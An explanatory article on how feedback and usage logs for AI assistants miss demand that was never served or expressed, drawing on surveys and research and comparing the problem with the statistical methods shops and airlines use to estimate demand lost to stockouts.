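# Correcting AI preference data for demand that was never served or expressed

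## What do feedback and usage logs leave out?

Developers train and evaluate AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude partly on users' ratings, their comparisons between replies, and records of everyday use. A usage log records the requests, replies and user actions from a deployed assistant, so it contains little or nothing about people who stayed away or questions people kept to themselves.

Shops and airlines have long had a similar problem, because sales fall short of demand whenever a product runs out. *Bayesian Inference of Arrival Rate and Substitution Behavior from Sales Transaction Data* (2015) estimates that a bakery would have sold 791 more oatmeal cookies and 1,535 more chocolate chip cookies over 151 periods if its shelves had stayed full. Specialists use the term "unconstraining" for estimating what demand would have been without limits on supply. Whether the same methods can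 correct feedback and usage data for AI assistants depends on how those data are generated.

### How an assistant learns from people

Preference learning means fitting a model of what people want from their choices, ratings or behaviour. The best-known form for assistants is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2026) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and rates the reply's quality with a single number. Finally, the assistant generates many replies to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely.

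Much of the data for the reward model comes from paired comparisons, in which a person reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training then pushes the score of the chosen reply above the score of the other. It uses a formula called the Bradley–Terry model, which calculates the probability that a person prefers one reply from only the gap between the two scores. Lambert points out that the chosen reply is often just the better of the two shown, and both may be wrong.

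The person comparing replies may be a paid worker or an ordinary user. ChatGPT, for example, has at times shown users two replies and asked which they liked more. Many products also have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model on "Love" reactions, which users of its Meta AI chatbot can leave by pressing and holding on a reply. Other signals, such as copying a reply, take no extra effort. All of these signals require a prompt that somebody typed and a reply that the assistant gave. The final training step also needs prompts, ideally ones that represent the tasks the model should be good at. If developers draw those prompts from a log, they carry the log's gaps into training.

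### Four points at which a want can disappear

A woman filling in a claim form for a disability benefit wants help because she cannot work out what one of the questions means. Her wish for help can drop out of the data at four points, similar to the four points at which a bakery can miss what its customers want.

She may never open an assistant, in which case the log holds nothing about her. Some evidence suggests that people who don't use assistants want different things from those who do. For *Attention to Non-Adopters* (2025), Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues interviewed 23 Americans who rarely or never used chat models, and surveyed 230 people, some of them regular users. The interviewees struggled with insurance policies, immigration and personal finance, where the right answer depends on a person's circumstances, as it does on a benefits form. Many had nothing against AI. One had a younger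 sister who had offered ChatGPT lessons, but they never took place. Paid raters do not fill the gap, because only 5% of online crowdworkers in the US had never used a chat model. Tracking people's wider browsing does not fill it either. According to *The New Shape of Search* (2026), a study of web visits in the US and Britain, observing a panel of users cannot reveal how much demand assistants have created or destroyed.

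Suppose instead that the applicant opens the assistant, looks at the text box and closes it again. She may assume that a chatbot cannot help with a government form, or she may be unable to put her difficulty into words. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) notes, in connection with personalised AI, that people often struggle to state their needs even when asked. *User First Intelligence* (2026), a paper on search analytics, cites work from 1968 on the gap between a need and the request that a search system can match. The provider may have a record that the app opened, but there is no conversation to log. The bakery customer who sees an empty tray and leaves without a word makes no request either, but the staff can know that the tray was empty. The provider's logs do not show whether the applicant doubted that the assistant could help or could not describe her problem.

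If she does type her question, the assistant may refuse to answer, get it wrong, or stop halfway. The log then contains her words, the reply, and whatever she did next, but no reply that helped her, so a rater who later compares two failed attempts can only pick the less bad one. She is like the bakery customer who asks at the counter for something that has sold out, except that the log records her request and a till would not.

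Refusals also depend partly on chance. *RAW* (2026), which presents a method for measuring how far refusals drive users out of a conversation, notes that the same model sometimes refuses a given prompt and sometimes does not. Failures can have longer effects too. *RAW* cites earlier research in which a single failure to make progress preceded about 45% of the cases where users abandoned a chatbot for the long term. *Retailer response to wholesale stockouts* (2019) describes a similar worry among suppliers of ordinary goods, that a customer will hesitate to order again after one stockout. A refusal can keep a user away weeks later, but the log will show only that the user stopped coming.

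Researchers can also remove failed requests later, when they clean the data. MS MARCO, a collection of search queries widely used to train and test search engines, leaves out queries for which its assessors found no answer. *On Survivorship Bias in MS MARCO* (2022) reports a manual check of 150 such queries. Only 4 were ill-formed, and for another 20 the assessors had overlooked a passage that answered the question.

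In the last case, the assistant seems to succeed. It explains the question, and the applicant completes her form by hand and closes the app. The log holds her request and the reply but no reaction, so it doesn't show whether the reply helped. A lot depends on how developers label such replies. In the Meta AI data, a reply with a Love reaction is labeled 1 and every other reply is labeled 0, so the answer that helped the applicant gets the same label as one that infuriated someone. These labels work well for predicting who will leave a Love reaction but are a poor measure of who got help.

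Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write the difficulty as a product:

Y = Y* × T

Here Y* is 1 if the user liked the reply, and T is 1 if she is inclined to act on it, such as by copying it. The log records only Y, which is 0 if she disliked the reply, was not inclined to act on it, or both. The mix of these reasons varies by task, because people copy good factual answers but rarely copy small talk, even when they enjoy it.

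The users who do react are unrepresentative, because most have strong feelings and unhappy users are more likely to respond than happy ones. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) warn that a plain average of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can be off by 40 to 50 percentage points from an assistant's true quality. They tested a statistical correction on simulated feedback. With an operator's rough knowledge of how likely users are to press each button, it came within 4 to 13 points of the true value. Comparable models without that knowledge were off by 22 to 33 points.

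Using a second language model to grade conversations that nobody rated may be unreliable. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) reports that when a model fixed its reply only because a user had complained, language-model judges often preferred a worse reply to the corrected one.

Unserved demand means requests that the assistant refused, failed to fulfill or cut off. Unexpressed demand means wants that never became requests, because the person did not use the assistant or did not ask. The applicant who got her answer and left without giving feedback fits neither term, because the assistant met her demand and only her opinion of the result is missing.

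### Censored and truncated data

Statisticians call an observation censored when the analyst knows that a case exists but knows only that its value lies above or below some limit. Whether data are censored in this sense affects how much an analyst can hope to repair. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026), in which AI agents run simulated businesses, contains an example. One day a shop sold 7,469 grams of potatoes and had none left for 2 of its 16 opening hours, so demand was at least 7,469 grams. The agent multiplied sales by 16/14 and estimated demand at about 8.5 kilograms, which is reasonable if customers arrive evenly through the day. On the previous day, the shop had no potatoes during any of its 16 opening hours, so it sold none, and the agent did not use that zero in its estimate.

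Data are truncated when some cases are missing entirely, so that even their number is unknown. For example, a bakery's receipts may record 40 customers, but they would be the same whether 5 or 500 other people had wanted a cookie and stayed at home.

The potato estimate depended on knowing how many hours the product was out of stock. Without that information, estimates can be badly wrong. In *Approximate Bayesian Inference in Linear State Space Models for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (2017), a forecasting model that ignored whether a product was in stock treated zero sales as zero demand, and its forecast dropped to zero. A second version treated the out-of-stock days as missing observations, which removed the false zeros but increased the uncertainty about those days.

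Leaving out stockout days is safe enough when the shelf was empty from the start. It is less safe when a product sells out because many people want it, since the analyst then discards the busiest days. *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring* (2026) describes skipping censored cases as "natural but flawed". With a stock record, the analyst can do better by estimating what *Stochastic Predictive Analytics for Stocks in the Newsvendor Problem* (2025) calls frustrated sales, the potential sales that exceed the available stock.

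An assistant's refusals, error messages and daily message limits also show where supply stopped, if the log records them as such. *Prediction-Assisted Pricing and Admission for LLM APIs with Stochastic Token Consumption* (Wong, 2026), a study of how to price and ration language-model services, argues for keeping such records. If a timeout keeps an offer off a user's screen, an analyst who counts that user as uninterested will underestimate demand. Wong makes a similar point about replies cut off by a length cap. Their natural length is at least the cap, so it is censored like the potato sales.

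A usage log has no record of an applicant who never opened the assistant. If the log contains 1,000 questions about benefits forms, the number of people who needed help could be 1,100 or 100,000, and an analyst can't tell which from the questions alone. It helps to check what each row in the data represents. A table of requests omits a registered user who asked nothing this week, while a table of accounts lists that user with zero requests. The analyst can therefore count inactive users from the accounts table, but not people who never opened an account.

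### Existing work on assistants

Using retail methods on assistant data is so far a proposal. Ten searches of the preprint server arXiv in late 2026 found no paper that applies unconstraining to preference data or helpfulness scores. The searches did not cover journals, the trade press or companies' internal work, so somebody may have tried it.

The idea has some basis. Retail researchers often describe a shopper's choice among products with a logit model, in which each option's appeal determines the probability that the shopper chooses it. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains that reward learning also uses this model heavily.

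Several papers use related tools for other purposes. Wong's pricing study uses synthetic data and deals with revenue and computing capacity. Liu, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents*, take a retail model for deciding which products to stock and apply it to the file of standing instructions that a coding agent reads at the start of each session. The transcripts they use as feedback show how the agent handled the instructions it had, but a missing instruction becomes apparent only when its absence causes a failure. Even then, the curator learns how often the gap appears but not how valuable filling it would be. *Spot The Bot* (2020) applies survival analysis, a standard tool for censored data, to how long a chatbot can pass for human. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) concerns logs in which the choice of model is confounded with other factors, and uses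 randomised data as its unbiased baseline. The corrections by Morandi and Viswanathan and by Wang and colleagues deal with users who received a reply but gave no feedback on it.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, come closest to putting a retail idea inside a reward model. They let raters reject every reply by adding an outside option, the economists' term for choosing nothing on offer. Rejection has a score of zero, so a positive score means that a reply is acceptable for that prompt, which an ordinary comparison cannot show. In their experiments, a cautious setting let through 70% fewer unacceptable replies than the usual method of taking the best-scoring reply from a batch. Such a model could register the applicant's disappointment if she typed her question and could reject the answers, but not if she never asked, because there would be no prompt for it to score.

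## How much demand is missing from data about AI assistants?

Evidence about people who never type a prompt has to come from outside the logs, mostly from surveys. Researchers gathered most of it for other purposes, and it covers some gaps much better than others.

### People who never open an assistant

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults from a panel that represents the US population. *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51% never use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. The share is 34% among adults under 30 and 77% among those 65 and older.

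Pew asked the non-users about five possible reasons for not using chatbots. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60% of them, worry about personal information for 54%, and doubt about accuracy for 45%. Not knowing how to use a chatbot was a major reason for 29% and a minor one for another 26%. These reasons suggest very different amounts of missing demand, since people who don't know how to use a chatbot may have plenty to ask it, while uninterested people may have nothing. Respondents rated each reason separately, so the groups overlap. Someone can lack interest because nobody has shown them what a chatbot does, so the 60% is a poor estimate of how many people have freely chosen not to use one.

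Most non-users don't expect to start using chatbots soon. When Pew asked about the next 12 months, 67% said they were unlikely to use one, including 40% who said they were not at all likely to. Another 12% were unsure. The remaining 21%, or about 11% of all US adults, thought it at least somewhat likely. This is close to the recent pace of growth. Chatbot use rose about 16 points between the summer of 2024, when Pew's figure was 33% (Novak, 2026, *Just 16% of Americans Believe AI Will Positively Impact Society*), and February 2026.

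The 51% of adults whom Pew counts as non-users depends on what counts as use. SSRS, which also runs a probability-based panel, found that in the same month 52% of Americans had used at least one major AI platform in the past week. That is more than the 49% Pew found using chatbots at all, so the two surveys were probably measuring different things. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reports that 60% of US adults read AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results, so at least 11% of adults must read these summaries without using a chatbot. Chatbot providers have no record of what these people wanted, although a search company does.

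Pew's survey does not show what the absent people would ask for, but an online survey by Zhou and colleagues asked 136 non-adopters and 94 adopters to choose the three tasks that mattered most to them. Non-adopters were over four times more likely than adopters to choose physical tasks, and 60% more likely to choose caring for others. Adopters more often chose creative tasks, reading and writing, and finding their way around technology.

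The researchers' interviews give some idea of what help with such tasks could involve. More than half of the 23 interviewees brought up domestic work, and a lot of that work is planning. One interviewee, who had to find times to see pupils from two grades together, thought a model that knew all the schedules would be "a huge headache reliever". Another still had trouble finding a dentist after almost two years in the area and blamed online booking systems that didn't work.

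This is useful evidence about people's lives, but weaker evidence about demand for an assistant. A man may rank caring for his disabled mother as the most important thing he does and still have nothing he would ask a chatbot. The study also included only people who could take part online, which may be why age made little difference to adoption in this sample but a large difference in Pew's. Education, location and gender mattered more. Women were 30% less likely than men to be adopters, and rural participants were 40% less likely than urban ones.

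Zhou and colleagues define a non-adopter as someone who uses chat models once every couple of months or never, and an adopter as someone who uses them at least a few times a week. Some non-adopters therefore appear in usage data, though rarely, and a person who opens ChatGPT every other week belongs to neither group.

Their comparison between crowdworkers and the public has a similar problem. In a September 2025 survey of 500 US workers on Prolific, a site that recruits people for paid online studies, 5% had never used a chat model. They contrast this with a Pew finding from June 2025 that 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT. This exaggerates the gap, because the Pew figure counts people who have used only Gemini or Copilot as non-users.

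For the same reason, the fall from 66% in 2025 to 51% in 2026 is not a trend. Novak reports that use of ChatGPT alone rose from 34% to 44% between the two surveys, so about 56% of adults still did not use it. Even against Pew's 51% for all chatbots, which is a fairer comparison, people without experience are only about a tenth as common among crowdworkers on Prolific as in the population.

Existing users may share some of the needs that non-adopters described. Google reports disproportionately high use of AI for dealing with government and professional services. A log could hold thousands of questions about benefits forms, all from people who were comfortable asking a chatbot. Applicants who don't use chatbots may need the same facts but a different kind of reply. Zhou and colleagues note, for example, that long answers can be a barrier for people who speak English as a second language.

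### Wants that never become requests

People who already use assistants also want things they never ask them for. The best-known attempt to measure such wants at work is WORKBank, a database described in *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025). The team built it between January and May 2025 from the answers of 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations, covering 844 tasks done on computers. For each task, workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they would want an AI system to do it for them if it could do the task completely. The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the tasks, even after the survey prompted workers to think about job security and how much they enjoyed the work.

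Shao and colleagues then compared these wishes with usage records from Claude.ai, the website for Anthropic's chatbot. The ten occupations with the strongest average desire for automation accounted for only 1.26% of usage. They take this as a sign that usage reflects early adopters and particular kinds of job, and that surveys can find needs that do not yet appear in logs.

The 1.26% means little without the number of people in those ten occupations. If they make up 1% of workers, they use Claude slightly more than their numbers would predict, but if they make up 10%, they use it about an eighth as much as expected. Some occupations have a hundred times as many workers as others, so the 9.6% that these ten would have if all 104 occupations had equal shares is not a sensible benchmark.

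The way Anthropic assigns conversations to occupations adds more uncertainty. The usage data come from *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), a study by Anthropic researchers. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) explains that the researchers used Claude to match each conversation to a work task in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and took the occupation from the task. A nurse who asks for help with a spreadsheet formula may therefore be counted as a data analyst. Claude is also a small part of the market. Novak reports that 6% of US adults used it in Pew's 2026 survey, compared with 44% for ChatGPT.

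The usage data are almost two years old, dating from December 2024 and January 2025, and AI has since spread further at work. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work in November 2025, with the fastest growth in the latest quarter. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) analyses conversations from the same month and finds more than 3,000 different work tasks. The ten most common tasks, most of them related to coding, made up 24% of the conversations, so usage was still concentrated on a few kinds of work. Finding out whether the occupations at the top of WORKBank's list had caught up would take a new match between the two datasets, along with employment figures.

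Suppose the match still showed a large gap. Shao and colleagues recruited workers through Prolific, the freelance site Upwork and LinkedIn, so many had probably tried a chatbot already. They might not have used one for the tasks they wanted help with because their employer didn't allow it, because the idea never occurred to them, or because they knew the tool wasn't good enough. The survey question assumed a system that could do the whole task, but the 52 AI experts who assessed current systems rated some of the most wanted tasks as beyond those systems' abilities. Workers who don't ask for help with such tasks still want it, but persuading them to use the existing product more would not provide it.

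In April 2026, Anthropic also launched a survey that includes a question about what people would ideally want from AI. In its June report, which presents the first results, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had been unable to see Claude's effects outside user sessions. A survey can reveal wants that users never typed, but it covers non-users only if it samples them too.

### Conversations that researchers remove

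Other requests are logged, but researchers remove them before publishing an analysis. The AI Observatory, a project by researchers at Stanford, MIT and elsewhere, has tried to measure how much is removed. Guo, in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, says the team pooled 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets. About 5,000 people had these conversations with 52 models between 2023 and 2025, and had consented to their collection. The team submitted its paper, *The AI Observatory: A Public Measure of Real-World AI Use*, to the NeurIPS 2026 machine-learning conference.

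*Institutions and Political Economy* (Mint Research, 2026) reports that the Observatory team applied Anthropic's method for selecting conversations about work to its own sample and found that it would remove 48% of the conversations. Health and relationships came up in 44.2% of those removed, compared with 31.2% in Anthropic's analysis. Sexual content came up in 16.7%, compared with 2.4%, and harassment and hate in 27.5%, compared with 5.66%.

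Anthropic was open about the filter. Deep Ganguli, who leads its societal impacts team, explained in Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) that the company keeps "only conversations that are actually about work". It makes sense for a study of the economy to leave out a conversation about a divorce, but readers can mistake such a study for a picture of everything people want from an assistant. Anthropic's later report partly fixes this by labelling conversations as work, education or personal use. Work makes up 46% of consumer use in that report, so a strict work filter would remove roughly half of Claude's own consumer conversations too.

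The 48% also depends on the Observatory's unusual mix of sources, which includes chats that people chose to share publicly and conversations from sites for comparing models. Donors may hold back their most sensitive conversations, in which case the true share of personal use would be higher. A larger and newer collection also suggests more personal use. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, an opt-in panel of 73,852 people in the US shared their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. Health was the main subject of one conversation in ten, more than any other subject, including work.

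A company can remove much less when its purpose is different. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three outside groups, at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR, each analyse roughly 250,000 conversations through a privacy-preserving tool. Anthropic withheld or redacted results covering about 3% to 4% of the conversations because the results described how users got around its safeguards.

OpenAI's usage research excludes business and education accounts, logged-out users, people under 18, banned or deleted accounts, and anyone who had opted out of training, according to the news site The Decoder. Some of these exclusions protect privacy, but they also leave schoolchildren, who may want quite different help from adults, out of the published results. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that recent company reports do not mention erotic content, despite ample evidence that people ask for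 it, though the companies may have counted it under a broader heading such as writing.

Academic researchers make similar cuts. Many rely on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for sharing their chats. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) notes that the released non-toxic version excludes conversations flagged as toxic. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) starts with 478,498 English conversations from WildChat, then drops explicit and adversarial ones and those in which the model refused immediately, before sampling 100,000. The stated reason for dropping immediate refusals is that they usually follow invalid input and leave no exchange to study. That is reasonable for a paper about failures that users don't notice, but an analyst who reused the sample to estimate unserved demand would be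 missing the clearest cases. MS MARCO's exclusion of unanswered queries creates a similar gap.

### Heavy users in public data

WildChat also has an unusual set of users. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared it with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, using Copilot conversations from April to September 2024. They sampled 11,905 people who had not used Copilot in the previous three months, so most were probably new to it. They drew about 250 people for each number of active days, from one to 50 or more, because most people use a chatbot on only a few days and a simple random sample would have contained very few heavy users. In the table, light users were active on 1 to 10 days and heavy users on 26 or more.

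| Share of conversations about | Light Copilot users | Heavy Copilot users | Light WildChat users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Entertainment | 4.8% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Even WildChat's light users ask about programming nearly three times as often as Copilot's light users do, and about travel only a fifth as often. To compare the whole range of subjects, Hicke and Tomlinson used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each of two distributions lies from their average and equals zero when they match. WildChat's divergence from Copilot's light users was 0.28 for subjects and 0.34 for types of task, but only 0.19 and 0.26 from Copilot's heavy users. Developers have used WildChat to fine-tune models and build benchmarks, so what its users ask for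 can affect models that other people use.

The difference likely arises because WildChat's data came from free chatbots on Hugging Face, a site where programmers share models and datasets. Large numbers of prompts followed identical templates for jobs such as translation, so some of the traffic was not conversation. Hicke and Tomlinson left out the months with the most such traffic. Part of the remaining difference may be because people who open a chatbot inside a search engine naturally look things up. The comparison is also two years old, and it identifies WildChat users only by scrambled internet addresses, which several people may share.

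Copilot's heavy users also appeared to complete more of their tasks than light users did, by 19.3 percentage points for summaries and 3.6 points for simple lookups. But a language model classified each task as complete or incomplete, and when two people checked a sample, they agreed with each other only 62% of the time. In WildChat, many of the conversations that the model marked as incomplete had no clear task, such as those where the user typed only "Hi". Some of those users were surely just trying the tool out. Others, like the benefits applicant, may have been unable to put their difficulty into words, and the log doesn't show which were which.

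Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual users' habits hardly changed over their time with Copilot. People who became heavy users behaved differently from the start, and the differences between activity levels were about ten times larger than the changes in any one user's behavior over time. This suggests that light users are not just heavy users at an early stage. The missing demand therefore matters more, because heavy users' requests can't be relied on to show what light users will want later.

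Copilot's users did change as a group, because newcomers had different habits. Over six months, simple lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2%, and text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. These newcomers are about the closest a log can come to showing missing people, since they were missing from it a few months earlier. In many respects, they resembled heavy users more than earlier newcomers did. This fits poorly with the idea that people who have yet to arrive mainly want help with household and other everyday matters. Still, someone who started using Copilot in mid-2024 was early compared with the whole population, and may have little in common with a 70-year-old who still hasn't used a chatbot in 2026.

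### From missing people to missing requests

All these figures count people, occupations or conversations that a dataset leaves out, but none of them measures unmet demand. For instance, many of the conversations that a work filter removes ended with a good answer.

Pew's survey measures how many people don't use chatbots but not how much they would ask, so it is compatible with very different estimates of missing demand. In a group of 100 adults that matches its results, 49 use chatbots and 51 do not. If each user makes ten requests a week, the logs hold 490 requests. If all 51 non-users would also make ten requests each under better conditions, the logs miss 510 out of 1,000, or 51% of demand. If only the 11 non-users who think they may start within a year would ask anything, the missing share is 18% at ten requests each a week and about 2% at one. These estimates all leave out what the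 49 users wanted but never typed.

*Measuring AI Diffusion*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, comes closer to an estimate for poorer countries. It uses anonymous data from Microsoft products, adjusted for access to devices, to calculate the share of working-age people who use AI in 148 economies. The share rises strongly with national income, but people with internet access in lower-income countries use AI enough for the researchers to infer "substantial latent demand" in the rest of the population. Shops use similar reasoning when they estimate what they would have sold on days a product was out of stock from sales on days it was available. The inference works if people without internet access would want AI about as much as people who have it. In poor countries, people who are online are likely to be younger, richer and better educated than those who are not, so the inference may well overstate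 how many others would use AI if they could.

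## How do shops and airlines estimate demand they could not serve?

Missing demand is easiest to estimate when a product sold out on some days and not on others, because sales equal demand on the days with stock left over. On the sold-out days, sales can fall short of demand but never exceed it, so averaging over more days doesn't cancel the error. The simplest methods treat each product separately and assume that customers who find it sold out leave with nothing.

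### Why the error can grow over time

Suppose demand at a bakery alternates between 8 and 12 loaves a day, and the baker starts by baking the average, 10. Her sales alternate between 8 and 10, so they average 9. If she treats that as the average demand and bakes 9, her sales will average 8.5, and her next forecast will be lower again. Eventually she bakes about 8 loaves a day and turns customers away every other day, although it looks from her records as if she is meeting demand almost perfectly.

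Airlines call a similar decline the spiral-down effect. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) works out conditions under which it happens. In the paper's account, an airline sells seats on the same flight at a low and a high fare, and holds some back for people who will pay the high one. Some customers who would pay the high fare buy the cheap ticket if they can get it. The airline therefore sells few high-fare tickets, concludes that few people want them, and holds back fewer seats on the next flight. More customers then find a cheap ticket, and high-fare sales fall again.

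The conference version of the paper, by Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), has an example with 100 seats, a high fare of 1 and a low fare of 0.7. On average, 50 customers want only the low fare, 50 will pay only the high fare, and 50 are flexible. The best policy is to hold back 95 seats for the high fare. An airline that doesn't know about the flexible customers would calculate 70, which is too low but not disastrous. But if it keeps updating that calculation from its high-fare sales, the number drifts down towards zero, and revenue ends up about a quarter below the best achievable.

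This can happen even if the airline counts every customer who asks for a high-fare ticket after the flight is full, so correcting for sold-out flights is not always enough to stop the spiral. Uncorrected sales can also cause a spiral, as they did at the bakery. *A maximum entropy joint demand estimation and capacity control policy* (Maglaras and Eren, 2010) describes a rule by van Ryzin and McGill that avoids the spiral without estimating demand. The airline holds back more high-fare seats after a flight on which they sold out, and fewer after one on which they didn't.

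### Three estimates from the same eight days

Over eight days, a shop sells 2, 3, 4+, 4+, 5, 6, 7+ and 8 units of a product, where a plus sign means the product sold out. Average sales are 4.875 units a day. If anyone was turned away, average demand was higher, because sales on the three sold-out days are only a minimum for demand.

Dropping the sold-out days leaves sales of 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8 units, which average 24/5, or 4.8. This is even lower because the shop sold an average of 5 units on the sold-out days.

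The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool in medical statistics since 1958, uses all eight days. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (Kumar and Mouchtaki, 2026) explains it as a way of passing weight between observations. Each day starts with a weight of 1/8, and the analyst works upwards from the lowest sales. A day with stock left over keeps its weight. When a day sold out, the analyst divides its weight equally among all the days with higher sales, since its true demand was probably somewhere among theirs.

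The days with sales of 2 and 3 had stock left, so each keeps its weight of 1/8, or 2/16. The two days with 4+ have a combined weight of 4/16, which is split equally among the four days with higher sales, raising each of those to 3/16. The days with 5 and 6 keep that weight. The 3/16 from the day with 7+ moves to the only higher day, the one with 8, which ends up with 6/16.

| Sales | Starting weight | Weight after the 4+ days | Final weight |
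|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/16 | 2/16 | 2/16 |
| 3 | 2/16 | 2/16 | 2/16 |
| 4+ and 4+ | 4/16 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 |
| 6 | 2/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 |
| 7+ | 2/16 | 3/16 | 0 |
| 8 | 2/16 | 3/16 | 6/16 |

Multiplying each sales figure by its final weight gives the estimate:

(2×2 + 2×3 + 3×5 + 3×6 + 6×8) / 16 = 91/16 ≈ 5.69

This is 17% more than average sales. Textbooks usually write the same method as a product of probabilities. For example, 7/8 of the days had demand above 2, 6/7 of those had demand above 3, and of the four days when demand is known to have reached 5, 3/4 had demand above 5. Multiplying the three fractions gives a 9/16 chance that demand exceeds 5, which matches the combined weight of 6 and 8 in the table.

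With so few days, the estimate depends heavily on the day with the highest sales. If the shop had sold 12 units that day instead of 8, the estimate would be 7.19, while average sales would rise only to 5.375. If the shop had sold out that day too, there would be no day with higher sales to which its weight could be reassigned, and the data would set no upper limit on average demand.

The method also assumes that a sold-out day would have turned out like the other days with at least as much demand. A shop that stocks 4 units on quiet Mondays and 10 on busy Saturdays breaks this assumption, because the weight of a sold-out Monday goes partly to Saturdays, which makes the estimate too high. Treating Mondays separately would help. Kumar and Mouchtaki point out that the usual accuracy guarantees assume random limits, whereas managers choose stock levels. In *Adaptive Data-Driven Inventory Control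 with Censored Demand Based on Kaplan-Meier Estimator*, Huh, Levi and colleagues (2011) used the estimator to set stock levels repeatedly. Maglaras and Eren credit them with proving that the orders approach the best level over time.

Kumar and Mouchtaki instead studied a shop that must make one decision from old records. They calculated how much more it could lose, under the worst possible pattern of demand, than a shop that knew the true pattern. If the shop treats sales as demand, collecting more records can make its decision worse, because sold-out days can far outnumber the few on which it saw demand in full. Kaplan–Meier handles sold-out days better, but its worst case stopped improving after a few dozen sold-out days. Seeing demand in full on one of 50 days reduced the worst-case loss by about 23.5%, and seeing it on five reduced the loss by about 61%.

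### Filling in the sold-out days

Airline researchers often use another method, called expectation–maximization, or EM. The analyst first chooses a shape for demand, usually the bell curve of the normal distribution, and then finds the mean and standard deviation that best fit the records. The calculation goes in rounds:

1. Estimate the mean and standard deviation from the days with stock left over.
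2. Replace each sold-out figure with the demand one would expect on that day, given that demand was at least as large as the stock.
3. Recalculate the mean and standard deviation from all the days, including the replaced ones.
4. Go back to step 2 and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the replacement for a day that sold out with stock b is

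E[D | D ≥ b] = μ + σ × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), where z = (b − μ)/σ

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and 1 − Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the right of z. Suppose the mean is 100, the standard deviation is 20 and the shop sold out of 110 units. Then z is 0.5, the height is 0.352 and the area is 0.309. The ratio is 1.141, so the replacement is 100 + 20 × 1.141, or about 123. The shop turned away an estimated 13 customers that day.

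The 123 is an average over many possible values, from just above 110 to 150 or more. Treating it as a known sales figure would make the standard deviation too small, so the full method also fills in the expected square of demand.

In the eight-day example, EM starts from a mean of 4.8. The first round replaces each 4+ with 6.0 and the 7+ with 8.1, which raises the mean to 5.5. After several more rounds, the mean settles at about 5.72, very close to the Kaplan–Meier estimate.

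The two methods won't always agree, because EM depends on the assumed shape of demand, and that shape matters most where demand wasn't observed. For example, a product's demand might never fall below 80 but have a long tail of very busy days (an exponential distribution shifted up by 80). It could have the same mean of 100 and standard deviation of 20, but expected demand on a day that sold out at 110 would be 130. The shop would have turned away 20 customers on average, not the 13 estimated with a bell curve. More rounds of EM wouldn't fix this error, because with a bell curve they converge on the wrong answer.

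A shop can detect a bad choice of curve by comparing the fitted curve with demand on the days that had stock left. In this case, a bell curve would predict demand below 80 on about one day in six, but the shop would never see such a day. The comparison can't test the curve's shape above the highest stock level.

### Comparisons on airline and hotel data

Researchers usually test these methods by simulating demand, imposing limits on it, and checking how much of the original demand each method recovers. Weatherford and Pölt (2002), in *Better unconstraining of airline demand data in revenue management systems*, compared six methods this way. EM and the closely related projection detruncation were the most reliable. When limits affected 60% to 80% of the data, these two methods produced estimates of average demand that were 20% to 80% higher than those of simpler methods, and less biased.

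Škurla Babić, Ozmec-Ban and Bajić (2019), in *Evaluation of Unconstraining Methods in Airlines' Revenue Management Systems*, tested eight methods using the same simulated passengers on aircraft with 132, 164, 196 and 228 seats. They also found that EM and projection detruncation did best. On all but the smallest aircraft, dropping the records affected by limits underestimated demand by more on average than ignoring the limits did. On the smallest, both estimates were far too low.

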